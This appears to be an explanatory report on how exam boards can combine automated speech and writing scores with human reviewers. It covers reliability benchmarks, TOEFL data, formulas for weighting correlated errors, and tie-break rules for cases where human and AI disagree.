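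Uto applied the benchmarks to quadratic weighted kappa, an agreement measure that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. Kappa is close to the correlation between two sets of scores when they have the same average and spread, and lower when they don't. In simulations on a scale from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation of 2 for rater errors, a perfect scorer's kappa was 0.89, and the formula predicted 0.90. Kappa between the two raters was only 0.68.

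Real scores on essays by English learners almost exactly match the example above. Averaged over six traits, kappa was 0.50 between humans, and the benchmarks were 0.58 for a human-like scorer and 0.82 for a perfect one. A standard scorer built on the language model BERT reached 0.54, which is higher than the agreement between humans, even though the scorer was slightly worse than one human. A stronger system reached 0.69, but its developers divided the data differently, so the comparison is inexact.

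### How accurate speech scorers are

Uehara, who works at Aflo Technologies, used Uto's benchmarks to evaluate the ICNALE fluency scorer. The scorer reached 0.82, above the human-like benchmark of 0.60. It agreed with the consensus more closely than 81% of the 80 individual raters did, but less closely than the best of them.

One part of the scorer averages five measurements: the share of time spent pausing, the number of words between pauses, the speech rate, the frequency of long pauses, and the speech-recognition software's confidence in the words it heard. Uehara used earlier research to decide whether each measurement should raise or lower the score, without fitting anything to the human ratings. This part alone reached a correlation of 0.76. Combining it with a fluency score from a language model that read the transcript raised the correlation to 0.82.

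The test covered 130 speeches and only one criterion, fluency. When Uehara used different software to separate the learner's voice from the interviewer's, the correlation was about 0.78. Accuracy may also vary between groups of speakers. Correlations for the timing measurements alone ranged from 0.40 for Taiwanese speakers to 0.94 for Thai speakers. Each group had only about 20 speakers, so the difference could be due to chance.

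The timing measurements also correlated at 0.68 with ratings of sophistication, although they contain no information about what the speaker said. In this sample, fluent speakers tended to be better at everything else too. Once Uehara controlled for the overall rating, the correlation with sophistication fell to −0.30. A scorer based on timing would rank most candidates well on sophistication but would misjudge someone who speaks quickly and says little.

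A large operational exam gives a different result. The *TOEFL iBT Technical Manual* by Manna, Li and colleagues (2025) reports a correlation of 0.89 between AI and human speaking scores and 0.96 between two humans. For writing, the figures are 0.86 and 0.85. Although the manual labels these figures by section, they come from random samples of individual responses (1,521 for speaking), not candidates' section totals. The human-AI figures compare the AI with the average of two raters, so Uto's benchmarks apply. For speaking, the human-like benchmark is 0.97, well above the AI's 0.89. For writing, it is 0.88, so the AI is slightly less accurate than one human, even though its 0.86 is higher than the 0.85 between two humans.

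The speaking tasks help explain why the human raters agree so closely. In seven of the 11 questions, candidates repeat a sentence they have just heard, so raters know exactly what each candidate should have said and need much less judgment than for an open answer. The other four are interview questions, but Manna and colleagues give one figure for both types, so human agreement on the interview answers could be well below 0.96. The test also covers everyone from beginners to near-native speakers, and a wide range of ability raises correlations.

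Raters agree much less on longer spontaneous answers. *Using exemplar responses for training and evaluating automated speech scoring systems* (Loukina, Zechner and colleagues, 2018) studied answers of 45 to 60 seconds from a large English test. Two trained raters' scores correlated at only 0.59. The AI's scores correlated at about 0.65 with the human scores, most of which came from a single rater.

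The first two columns of figures below show the reported correlations. The last two show estimates of how well the AI and one human would correlate with the true score.

| Scores | Two humans | AI and human scores | AI and true score | One human and true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uehara, fluency | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Loukina and colleagues, spontaneous answers | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
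| Manna and colleagues, TOEFL speaking | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Manna and colleagues, TOEFL writing | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

After the correction, the AI scorers range only from 0.83 to 0.90, while the humans range from 0.61 to 0.98. Whether the AI is more accurate than a reviewer therefore depends mostly on the reviewer and the task. A trained rater checking repeated sentences is probably more accurate than the AI, but a single rater scoring a minute of free speech may well be less accurate. The estimates assume that the AI and the raters make independent errors, so they would be too favourable to the AI if it had learned the raters' habits.

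The meta-analysis *The human–machine correlation in automated speech evaluation* (2026) combines 392 correlations between human and machine scores from 67 studies of English learners. The average correlation was 0.65. It was highest for delivery, which combines fluency and pronunciation (0.78), followed by content (0.57) and grammar and vocabulary (0.50). The average rose from 0.60 in studies from 2007–2010 to 0.68 in those from 2018–2024. The studies covered monologues and simulated conversations, but not live conversation between people.

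The meta-analysis compares these averages with a common minimum of 0.70 and concludes that AI scorers are not yet accurate enough for high-stakes exams without human raters. But it does not correct the correlations for rater error, so whether an AI scorer reaches 0.70 depends partly on how reliable the human scores are. If the human scores had a reliability of 0.6, an observed correlation of 0.65 would mean a correlation of 0.84 with the true score. With a reliability of 0.8, it would mean 0.73. The meta-analysis also found higher correlations in studies where the raters agreed more with one another and where they were trained (0.66, against 0.52 for untrained raters).

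Correlations were also higher for candidates' total scores (0.72) than for single responses (0.56), because errors partly cancel when several responses are combined. A board should compare the AI and its reviewers on the same measure, either total scores or single responses. An AI's accuracy on a whole test is weak evidence of whether a reviewer should change its score on one response.

### Learning from noisy scores

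Rater error also gets into the scores that the AI learns from, but random errors should largely cancel out during training.

A 2018 study by Loukina and colleagues trained seven types of model on each of two sets of responses. One set had nearly 700,000 responses with ordinary scores, mostly from one rater each. The other had about 16,500 "exemplar" responses whose scores several experts had agreed on. The researchers then tested the models on held-out responses from both sets.

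| Linear regression model trained on | Correlation on ordinary responses | Correlation on exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| All ordinary training responses | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Exemplars | 0.64 | 0.79 |

Cleaner training scores made almost no difference to the correlation between AI and human scores, while cleaner test scores raised it by about 0.15. Part of that increase arises because responses on which experts agree tend to be clear examples of their level, which are easier for an AI to score. Training on these exemplars did help when there was little training data. With 1,000 training responses, the model trained on exemplars reached a correlation of 0.77 on the exemplar test, against 0.74 for the model trained on ordinary scores. An exam board with a limited budget for expert scoring will usually gain more by spending it on test data.

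Loukina and colleagues also examined 80 of the responses on which the AI and human scores differed most. In 25 of them, the human scoring was inconsistent. In another 18, the speech-recognition software had made a particularly poor transcript. In many of the rest, the AI gave too much credit to incoherent answers that contained fluent or grammatical fragments, or too little to clear, relevant answers with long pauses. These errors are to be expected because the AI had no measurements of content. A reviewer who knew of these two weaknesses could look for them, but always using the human score would have left many of the 25 inconsistently scored responses with the wrong score.

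Newer systems can also learn how much raters disagree. *Rubric-Guided Fine-tuning of SpeechLLMs for Multi-Aspect, Multi-Rater L2 Reading-Speech Assessment* (2026) describes a scorer trained on several raters' scores for each recording of a learner reading aloud. It gives a range as well as a score, and the range is wider when the raters disagree more.

Raters' consistent tendencies don't cancel out as random errors do, so an AI may learn them. Wind, Wolfe and colleagues found this with an essay scorer in *The Influence of Rater Effects in Training Sets*. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) similarly argues that a chatbot trained on people's preferences between answers can tolerate a good deal of random error, but is likely to learn errors that consistently favour one kind of answer. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't reliably prevent this.

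The way a board assigns raters can turn a rater's severity into a bias against a group. If severe and lenient raters each score a random mix of candidates, the AI learns a standard between the two. If the severe raters mainly score candidates from one country, their low scores correlate with that country's accent. The AI may then learn to mark down the accent, even in candidates those raters never scored.

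### Bias that the correction leaves in place

PRMSE, Uto's benchmarks and the correction for attenuation all estimate rater error from disagreement between raters, so they miss any bias that the raters share. Uto acknowledges that shared biases can make the benchmarks wrong.

An unbiased AI can get a lower PRMSE than a biased one. Suppose raters mark down one candidate in five by half a point because of an accent, and true scores, as estimated from these raters, have a variance of 0.5. An AI that has learned the bias and makes no other errors has a PRMSE of 1. An AI that ignores the accent and is otherwise perfect differs from the raters by 0.5 on a fifth of candidates, so its mean squared difference from them is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, and its PRMSE is 1 − 0.05/0.5 = 0.90. A board choosing between the two by PRMSE would therefore pick the biased AI.

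A milder version of the problem occurs when the same small group of raters provides both the training scores and the test scores. The AI can learn habits specific to that group, which will then raise its measured accuracy. Using different raters for the test reduces this risk, but it can't remove a bias that nearly all qualified raters share.

Finding such a bias takes evidence that doesn't come from the same kind of rater. To check for bias against an accent, a board could ask ordinary listeners to write down what they hear from speakers whom examiners marked down. According to the 2026 meta-analysis, untrained listeners are less consistent than trained raters but can provide useful evidence of how well a speaker communicates. If the listeners understand the accented speakers as well as they understand speakers with higher pronunciation scores, the examiners and the AI may both be wrong,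 however closely their scores agree.

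## Calculating whether a second judgment adds accuracy

An exam board that has estimated the accuracy of its AI and its reviewers can calculate whether adding a reviewer's score should bring results closer to the true score. In this calculation, a is the standard deviation of the AI's errors and h is that of the reviewer's errors. The error correlation, r, measures how strongly the two tend to err in the same direction on the same recordings. (In the Spearman-Brown formula, r stood for reliability.) It is 0 if the AI's errors don't help predict the reviewer's, and 1 if the reviewer's errors always rise and fall with the AI's.

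Assume for now that both scores are unbiased, meaning their errors average zero, and that the reviewer scores each recording without seeing the AI's score. The AI's average squared error is then a², and the reviewer's is h².

### Replacing, averaging and weighting

If the reviewer's score always replaces the AI's, the average squared error changes from a² to h². Replacement therefore helps only if h is less than a, regardless of how correlated the AI's and reviewer's errors are.

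The board could instead average the two scores. The error of the average is half the sum of the two errors, so

average squared error = (a² + h² + 2rah) ÷ 4

This is lower than a² only if

h² + 2rah < 3a²

If the errors are uncorrelated, a reviewer can improve the result even when h is as much as 1.73 times a. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) explains that human and AI scores both contain random errors, and that combining the scores reduces the effect of those errors. The errors cancel less as their correlation, r, increases. For a reviewer to improve the result, h must be below 1.30 times a at r = 0.5, and below a at r = 1.

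An equal average gives a poor judge as much influence as a good one. If the reviewer's score gets a weight of w and the AI's gets 1 − w, the average squared error is

(1 − w)²a² + w²h² + 2w(1 − w)rah

It is lowest when

w = (a² − rah) ÷ (a² + h² − 2rah)

Economic forecasters have used this formula since Bates and Granger proposed it in 1969, according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022). The denominator is the average squared difference between the two scores, which is positive unless they are always identical. The best weight is therefore positive only if a² is greater than rah, which means

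r < a/h

A reviewer who is more accurate than the AI should always get some weight, because a/h is then above 1. If the reviewer's errors are twice as large as the AI's, the reviewer should get weight only if r is below 0.5. When r is above a/h, the formula gives the reviewer's score a negative weight, and in practice the board should leave that score out.

The weight doesn't have to be exact. The average squared error is a parabola in w that equals a² when w is 0 and again when w is twice the best weight. Any weight between those two gives a lower error than the AI alone, and half the best weight gives three quarters of the possible reduction.

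### A worked example

Suppose the standard deviation of errors is 0.4 bands for the AI and 0.6 bands for the reviewer. The table shows the typical error in bands, calculated as the square root of the average squared error.

| Final score | r = 0 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Reviewer's score replaces the AI's | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Equal average | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Best weighted average | 0.33 | 0.39 |

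Replacing the AI's scores with this reviewer's makes them much less accurate, but averaging the two equally makes them somewhat more accurate if the errors are uncorrelated. The best weight on the reviewer is 0.31 when the correlation between the errors (r) is 0, but only 0.14 when r is 0.5. If the board assumes uncorrelated errors and uses 0.31 when r is really 0.5, the typical error is just over 0.40, which is no better than using the AI's scores alone.

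Adjusting for reviewers' severity can help as much as choosing a better weight. Suppose their severities vary with a standard deviation of 0.35 band. Removing this variation reduces the reviewers' error from 0.6 to √(0.6² − 0.35²), or 0.49, and with r = 0 the error of the equal average falls from 0.36 to about 0.32. Adjustment helps less if the errors are correlated, because removing severity unrelated to the AI's errors leaves the shared error in place. If r is 0.5 before adjustment, the error of the equal average falls from 0.44 to about 0.40, which only matches the AI alone.

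The previous section's accuracy estimates for real scorers lead to very different decisions. Once the board has rescaled a score to remove any stretching or shrinking, its error is √(1 − ρ²) ÷ ρ standard deviations of the true score, where ρ is the correlation between the score and the true score. For the fluency ratings that Uehara analysed, this gives an error of about 0.67 for the AI and 1.30 for a typical rater. Even if their errors were uncorrelated, averaging the two scores equally would increase the error to 0.73. Giving the rater a weight of 0.21 would instead reduce it to 0.60. On the spontaneous answers that Loukina, Zechner and colleagues studied, the errors are 0.62 for the AI and 0.83 for one rater, so an equal average helps if the correlation between their errors, r, is below about 0.45. In TOEFL speaking, where candidates repeat a sentence in most tasks, the AI's error is 0.48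 and the human's is 0.20. Replacing the AI's score with the human's more than halves the error, and an equal average would be less accurate than the human's score alone.

### Where correlated errors come from

A reviewer and an AI usually work from the same recording, so a bad microphone can hide the same word endings from both. They follow the same rubric, and if it leaves out something that matters in conversation, neither will score it. An AI trained on human scores may also share the raters' scoring habits.

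Whether a bias shared by the raters and the AI counts as an error depends on the standard. If the standard is the true score, defined as the average score qualified raters would give a recording, then their errors on that recording average zero. If the board picks a reviewer at random from that pool and hides the AI's score, the reviewer's errors will not correlate with the AI's. They can correlate if the reviewers are a particular group whose habits the AI has learned. They can also correlate if the board cares about a standard outside the rater pool, such as how well ordinary listeners understand the candidate, because a shared bias is then an error in both scores.

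In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model a person and an AI as each picking up some of the available cues. The person's and the AI's errors are correlated to the extent that the cues are the same. Suppose an AI picks up nine equally informative cues in a recording and a reviewer picks up four. These numbers match the example because squared error is inversely proportional to the number of cues. If the AI also picks up three of the reviewer's cues, r is 3 ÷ √(9 × 4), or 0.5. If it picks up all four, r is 0.67, which equals a/h, and the reviewer's judgment adds no accuracy. In this model, r < a/h means that the reviewer has picked up a cue the AI missed.

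Amin and colleagues focus mainly on people who receive advice from an AI and may treat agreement as independent confirmation when it comes from shared evidence. A follow-up paper, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), shows that a more capable AI can make people who do this less accurate, because it gives them more evidence to count twice. From data on 643 people answering multiple-choice questions with AI help, the paper also estimates that people made the opposite mistake, giving the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

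Human errors seem to overlap less with an AI's errors than another AI's errors do. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe actions by AI systems. The correctness of human and model answers correlated at 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two models. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of fake legal evidence, found correlations of 0.26–0.34 between humans and models and 0.66–0.84 between models. These correlations are for right-or-wrong answers, so a board can't use them as r for scores on a scale. The overlap can also grow if people see the AI's work first. With one kind of AI assistance in the study by Shi and colleagues, human accuracy on questions the model got wrong was 20.6%, compared with 36.7% without assistance, though they did not design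 the comparison to prove cause and effect.

A small study of a language exam also supports using a human as the second judge. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025), two trained raters and seven language models scored 120 pieces of writing by 30 learners of Chinese. One human and two AIs gave more reliable scores than three AIs. For replies to emails, however, one human and one AI were more reliable than one human and two AIs, because the second AI reduced the human's share of the average from a half to a third. The models were older, from ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and were less reliable than the human raters. With a more accurate AI, the best share for the human might be smaller.

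### Guaranteeing a gain under uncertainty

The formulas assume that the board knows a, h and r. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person who doesn't know how accurate an AI is can still be certain of gaining from it. They compare the result with the human alone, whereas an exam board deciding whether to add a reviewer would compare it with the AI alone.

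In their model, the person knows their own accuracy and can see how closely the AI's predictions resemble theirs, but not how closely the AI's predictions follow the truth. Frequent agreement could mean that both are usually right or that they make the same mistakes. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, and the AI's predictions have at least some minimum relationship with the truth, a small weight on the AI is guaranteed to reduce the average squared error. If the errors may be positively correlated, the guarantee requires

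γ < δ × (variance of the human's errors ÷ variance of the human's predictions)

Here γ is the largest covariance between the two sets of errors that the person considers possible, and δ is the smallest possible covariance between the AI's predictions and the truth. When γ is larger, the AI has to be more accurate, or the human less accurate, for the AI's predictions to improve the judgment. If the person knew all the quantities exactly, any new information in the AI's predictions would improve it.

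For the exam board the roles are reversed, and a gain is guaranteed only if r is below a/h in the worst case the board considers possible. Suppose a is 0.4, but the board knows only that h is between 0.5 and 0.7 and r is between 0 and 0.6. At the midpoints of these ranges, a weight of 0.23 on the reviewer would reduce the typical error to 0.37. In the worst case, h is 0.7, so a/h is 0.57. Since r is 0.6, any positive weight on the reviewer makes the scores worse. The board should expect a gain but can't guarantee one until it has measured the reviewers more precisely.

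Byun and Wilder then compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.963 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.216 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. Surprising events probably account for part of the ForecastBench correlation, because they make every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Exam scoring has no close equivalent to such events. Prompts that told the model to think differently often lowered the correlation but made it negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

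Correcting the humans' systematic errors improved accuracy much more than adding the AI did. On ForecastBench, the best rescaling of the human forecasts cut their average squared error from 0.514 to 0.154. Adding the AI's forecasts with the cautious rule left it at 0.154. An exam board may also gain more from adjusting its raters' scores than from combining them with another source.

### When the process has to choose

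Scores can be averaged without knowing which is better, but pass or fail decisions have no midpoint, so one judgment has to be chosen whenever the human and AI disagree. Overall accuracy is a weak guide to which one to choose. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) summarise a result by Peng and colleagues for predictors whose stated confidence matches how often they are right. Apart from trivial cases, any fixed rule for combining these predictors can do worse than the worse one.

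Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove what choosing well requires. They define synergy as a final decision that is more accurate on average than both the human alone and the AI alone. Provided the process keeps every answer on which human and AI agree, synergy occurs if and only if

- the human is right in more than half the disagreements that the process resolves in the human's favour, and
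- the AI is right in more than half the disagreements that it resolves in the AI's favour.

This is true because the final decisions differ from the AI's only where the human prevailed, and each of those differences either corrects a mistake or introduces one. The same argument applies to the human's decisions. If a board only wants to improve on the AI's accuracy, the first condition is enough.

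Suppose a reviewer and an AI disagree on 200 pass or fail decisions, and the AI is right in 120 of them. If the reviewer always overrules the AI, the review corrects 80 mistakes and introduces 120. If the reviewer overrules the AI in only 90 cases and is right in 60 of them, the review corrects 60 mistakes and introduces 30. A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can therefore still improve the decisions, but only by recognising when to defer to it.

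Campagner and colleagues checked the conditions in seven sets of medical decisions, in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then decided. They found synergy in three. In a study of knee scans, the doctors were right 76% of the time alone, the AI 80%, and the doctors with the AI 77%. The doctors kept a correct diagnosis in 202 cases where the AI was wrong, but kept a wrong one in 238 cases where the AI was right. In a study of bowel lesions, the corresponding counts were 954 and 251, and the doctors with the AI were right 80% of the time, compared with 77% for the doctors alone and 73% for the AI alone. In all four sets without synergy, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, who too often kept their own answer when the AI was right.

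An exam board could also ask a second human to settle disagreements between the first human and the AI. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) finds this promising when human and AI decisions are less correlated than the decisions of two humans.

### What to estimate, and how precisely

The board needs estimates of a, h and r, and of how much of h is severity that it can remove by adjustment. The next table starts from a = 0.4, h = 0.6 and r = 0.25 and changes one input at a time.

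| Change | AI alone | Equal average | Best weighted average | Best weight on reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| h = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| h = 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| a = 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| a = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| r = 0 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| r = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.14 |

A difference of 0.1 band in either the reviewer's or the AI's error can change whether an equal average helps. A smaller weight on the reviewer is safer. A fixed weight of 0.15 would improve on the AI alone in every row, and 0.25 would at worst match it. A reviewer also helps less as the AI improves. When a is 0.3, even the best weight reduces the error by only about 0.01 band.

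Bias adds to these errors. If a team of reviewers is 0.2 band too severe on average and the board hasn't corrected for it, their severity lowers final scores by an average of 0.2 band when their scores replace the AI's, and by 0.1 when the two are averaged equally.

The error correlation, r, is the hardest input to estimate. The board can have a panel rescore some recordings, subtract the panel's average from the AI's and the reviewer's scores, and correlate the differences, with a correction for error in the panel's average. That error enters both differences, so they can correlate even when the AI's and the reviewer's errors don't. In the worked example, if the true r is 0, the uncorrected calculation gives about 0.42 with a panel of two raters as noisy as the reviewer, and 0.13 with ten. The correction is to subtract the error variance of the panel's average from the covariance of the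 differences and from both their variances before calculating the correlation. The board should also leave the reviewer out of the panel. Even with a perfect panel, 100 recordings would give a standard error of about 0.09 for a correlation near 0.25.

Forecasters have long found that carefully estimated weights often do no better than equal ones. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) explains that an estimated weight can be further from the best weight than one half is. In simulations in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023), the best weight on one forecast was 0.25, yet with fewer than 1,000 observations the usual test detected less than half the time that equal weights were worse. A board with a few hundred rescored recordings should therefore not rely on the second decimal place of its weight. Equal weights are a sensible default when a and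 h are similar, but not when the reviewer is much less accurate than the AI.

Large testing programmes have more data. *Prediction of true test scores from observed item scores and ancillary data* (Haberman, Yao and Sinharay, 2015) uses results from people who took the GRE or TOEFL writing tests more than once to estimate the variances and covariances of errors, adjusting for how these people differ from typical candidates. It found that the best combination of human scores and computer measurements could make scores substantially more reliable. *Application of Best Linear Prediction and Penalized Best Linear Prediction* (Haberman, 2020) uses the approach on several tests, with automated speaking scores among the inputs.

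One set of weights may not suit every group of candidates. Yao, Haberman and Zhang (2019) point out in *Prediction of Writing True Scores in Automated Scoring of Essays* that the relationship between computer measurements and human scores can differ between groups, while a test normally has to score everyone by the same rule. Their calculation penalises weights whose results vary more between groups. A board with too little data for this can at least repeat the calculation for its largest groups, because a reviewer who adds nothing on average may still correct the AI's errors on an accent it handles badly.

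## Deciding who has the last word when human and AI disagree

Suppose an AI gives a spoken answer 3 out of 6 and a human rater thinks it deserves a 5. An exam board can handle the difference in four main ways:

- The reviewer sees the AI's 3 and may override it, so the answer gets a 5.
- The human and the AI score independently and the board averages their scores, so the answer gets a 4.
- The human scores some traits, such as content, and the AI scores others, such as pronunciation, so they never score the same thing.
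- The human and the AI score independently, and a second human decides if they differ. This is a tie-break rule.

If reviewers can override the AI, they always have the last word, even when they are less accurate than the AI. If the two scores are averaged, neither has the last word. A tie-break rule leaves the decision to a third person. Large exams often combine these arrangements.

### Averaging in TOEFL from 2019 to 2026

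On 1 August 2019, ETS, the organisation that runs TOEFL, began using both a human rater and SpeechRater, its automated speech scorer, to score every speaking response. According to ETS, each candidate's speaking score then came from eight ratings, four human and four automated, up from six. The TOEFL Resources blog post *some toefl details*, based on ETS events, reports that the two scores had equal weight and that a second human checked the answer if the scores were far apart. The ETS flyer *Using AI for faster and better scoring* (2024) mentions a second human review whenever the AI and the human disagree.

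Averaging human and SpeechRater scores worked well for the speaking section as a whole. ETS's *Reliability and Comparability of TOEFL iBT® Scores* (2020) reports a PRMSE (the share of true-score variance that the scores capture) of 0.76 for SpeechRater alone, 0.75 for human raters alone and 0.83 for the two together. Always replacing SpeechRater's score with the human's would therefore have been slightly worse than using no human at all, while combining them removed about 30% of SpeechRater's average squared error. If the two scores' errors were uncorrelated, an equal average would have reached a PRMSE of about 0.88, so the lower actual figure suggests an error correlation of roughly 0.4.

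The human's contribution varied between tasks. ETS also studied people who took the test twice within 30 days. The table shows how well their first writing scores predicted the human scores on their second attempt, measured by correlation.

| Scores from the first attempt | Integrated task | Independent task | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Human only | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
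| AI and human combined | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

On the independent task, adding the human made the prediction worse because the AI was the better predictor and the combination gave the human too much influence. A board that looked only at the totals would miss this.

According to TOEFL Resources, ETS did not use SpeechRater when a candidate asked for a score review, so a human had the last word. A human decision may be easier to defend to the candidate, but it isn't necessarily more accurate. If the reviewers were no better than the original raters, the review replaced a combined human and machine score with a less reliable human one.

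### Giving humans and AI different traits

Dividing the traits between software and human raters seems a natural way to use both, since software can count pauses precisely and people can judge whether an answer makes sense. Davis and Papageorgiou (2021) tested this idea on TOEFL speaking responses in *Complementary Strengths*. Human raters scored delivery, language use and topic development separately, while SpeechRater scored only delivery and language use. Davis and Papageorgiou then built four composite scores. One used only human trait scores, one replaced the human delivery score with SpeechRater's, one replaced the language-use score, and one replaced both.

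All three mixed composites were at least as reliable as the single overall score that human raters normally gave, probably because a composite contains several observations. But the all-human composite was the most reliable, and Davis and Papageorgiou found that reliability fell steadily as machine scores replaced human ones. The differences were small, according to *Humans vs Machines in TOEFL Speaking Scoring* (2022), a summary by the test-preparation company My Speaking Score. The split would have had the machine score delivery and language use, although human raters were no less reliable on those traits, and left humans to score topic development, on which they found it hard to agree.

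These results describe the SpeechRater of about 2021, and AI scorers now do much more. ETS's AI engine has scored TOEFL speaking responses since the January 2026 redesign, according to ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT® Enhancements* (2026). In interview answers, it measures coherence and vocabulary range as well as fluency and pronunciation. Manna and colleagues explain that human raters provide its training scores, take over scoring when its confidence is low, and regularly review a random sample. Other developers use language models that work from a transcript of the answer.

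An AI can therefore score every trait, and an exam board has to find out which traits its human raters score more accurately than the AI. Content is the most likely one, because the 2026 meta-analysis of automated speech scoring found lower correlations between human and machine scores for content than for delivery. However, some of that gap may come from disagreement among the human raters.

### Overriding compared with a tie-break

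People often use AI as an adviser that recommends a decision for a person to accept or reject. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared this arrangement with a tie-break rule, which they call the hybrid confirmation tree. They reanalysed 10 datasets containing 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. Every task had two possible answers. Doctors diagnosed skin cancer and bowel lesions. Other participants looked for deepfake videos, false headlines and fake hotel reviews, judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or predicted whether offenders would be rearrested.

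Berger and colleagues simulated the tie-break rule rather than running it live. For each case, they combined the AI's decision with the decisions of every possible pair of people who had judged without AI help. If the first person agreed with the AI, that decision stood. Otherwise, the second person's decision was final. The researchers then compared the results with the decisions of people who had seen the AI's answer.

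The tie-break rule was more accurate in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The overall gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The smallest gain, on beer reviews, could easily be due to chance.

The gain came from how each arrangement settled disagreements, which arose in about a third of cases. People who saw the AI's answer tended to keep their own. When they disagreed with a correct AI answer, they switched to it only 34% of the time, while an independent second person chose it 71% of the time. Overriding worked better when the AI was wrong. People then kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. But the AI was right in 77% of all cases, so accepting its correct answers mattered more.

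These averages also allow a rough comparison with the AI alone. In every 100 cases, a person disagreed with a correct AI about 21 times and with a wrong AI about 13 times.

| Arrangement | Correct AI answers overturned, per 100 cases | Wrong AI answers corrected, per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| A person sees the AI's answer and decides | 14 | 10 |
| A second person settles disagreements | 6 | 6 |

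By this estimate, overriding the AI made decisions three or four points less accurate than using the AI alone, and the tie-break rule only matched the AI's accuracy. The companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree*, reports less favourable results for the rule in six datasets. Only the deepfake dataset comes from one of these 10 studies. The rule was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than a majority vote of three humans and needed 28–44% fewer human decisions, but it was less accurate than the AI alone in all six datasets. An exam board could therefore gain a lot by replacing a panel of human markers with a tie-break rule, but it might gain nothing if it already has an accurate AI.

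The rule also takes more reviewing time than having one reviewer. Berger and colleagues report that it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, although the lowest rate in their figures for individual datasets is 20%, for experienced colonoscopists.

How well the rule works depends on who that second person is. In the five datasets where the same people judged with and without AI advice, Berger and colleagues divided them into low, middle and high performers. With a high performer breaking ties, the rule beat AI advice by 17 points for low performers and 5.6 points for other high performers. With a low performer breaking ties, it did 1 to 3.3 points worse than AI advice. An exam board with a few very accurate examiners should therefore have them settle disputes instead of giving first ratings.

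### When a tie-break beats the AI alone

Berger and colleagues also give a formula for the rule's accuracy. Suppose each human is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability q, and all their errors are independent. The final decision is right in three situations:

- The first human and the AI are both right, with probability pq.
- The first human is right, the AI is wrong and the second human is right, with probability p(1 − q)p.
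- The first human is wrong, the AI is right and the second human is right, with probability (1 − p)qp.

Adding these gives

accuracy = p² + 2p(1 − p)q

For the rule to beat the AI alone, this has to be greater than q. Moving the terms with q to one side gives p² > q(1 − 2p(1 − p)). The expression in brackets equals p² + (1 − p)², so the condition is

q < p² ÷ (p² + (1 − p)²)

The right-hand side is the probability that two humans are right, given that they agree. It sets the limit because the rule overturns the AI only when both humans disagree with it. If p is 0.75, the odds that one human is right are 3 to 1, and the odds that two who agree are right are 9 to 1. An AI that is right 90% of the time also has odds of 9 to 1, so its answer is exactly as reliable as the one the two humans agree on.

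| Accuracy of each human | AI accuracy below which a tie-break helps |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 |

If each human has an accuracy of 0.75, the tie-break rule raises an AI's accuracy from 0.85 to about 0.88, but lowers it from 0.95 to about 0.92. A single human who always overruled the AI would reduce both to 0.75. The tie-break rule can improve an AI that is considerably more accurate than either human, and when the AI is too accurate to benefit, the rule lowers its accuracy less than the single human would.

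When people can barely do a task themselves, accepting a good AI's answer works better than asking another person to break the tie. In the study of hotel reviews, people without help spotted fakes 51% of the time and the AI was right 87% of the time. By the formula, the tie-break rule would beat the AI alone only if the AI were right less than 52% of the time, and the rule's own accuracy would be about 69%. Berger and colleagues saw this effect when they compared the rule with AI advice that came with explanations or information about the AI's accuracy. Across 16 comparisons, which used another 50,390 decisions, the rule was better in 11, about the same in two and worse in three, and all three losses were on hotel reviews. The largest loss, six points, was to people who saw the AI's answer and knew how accurate it was.

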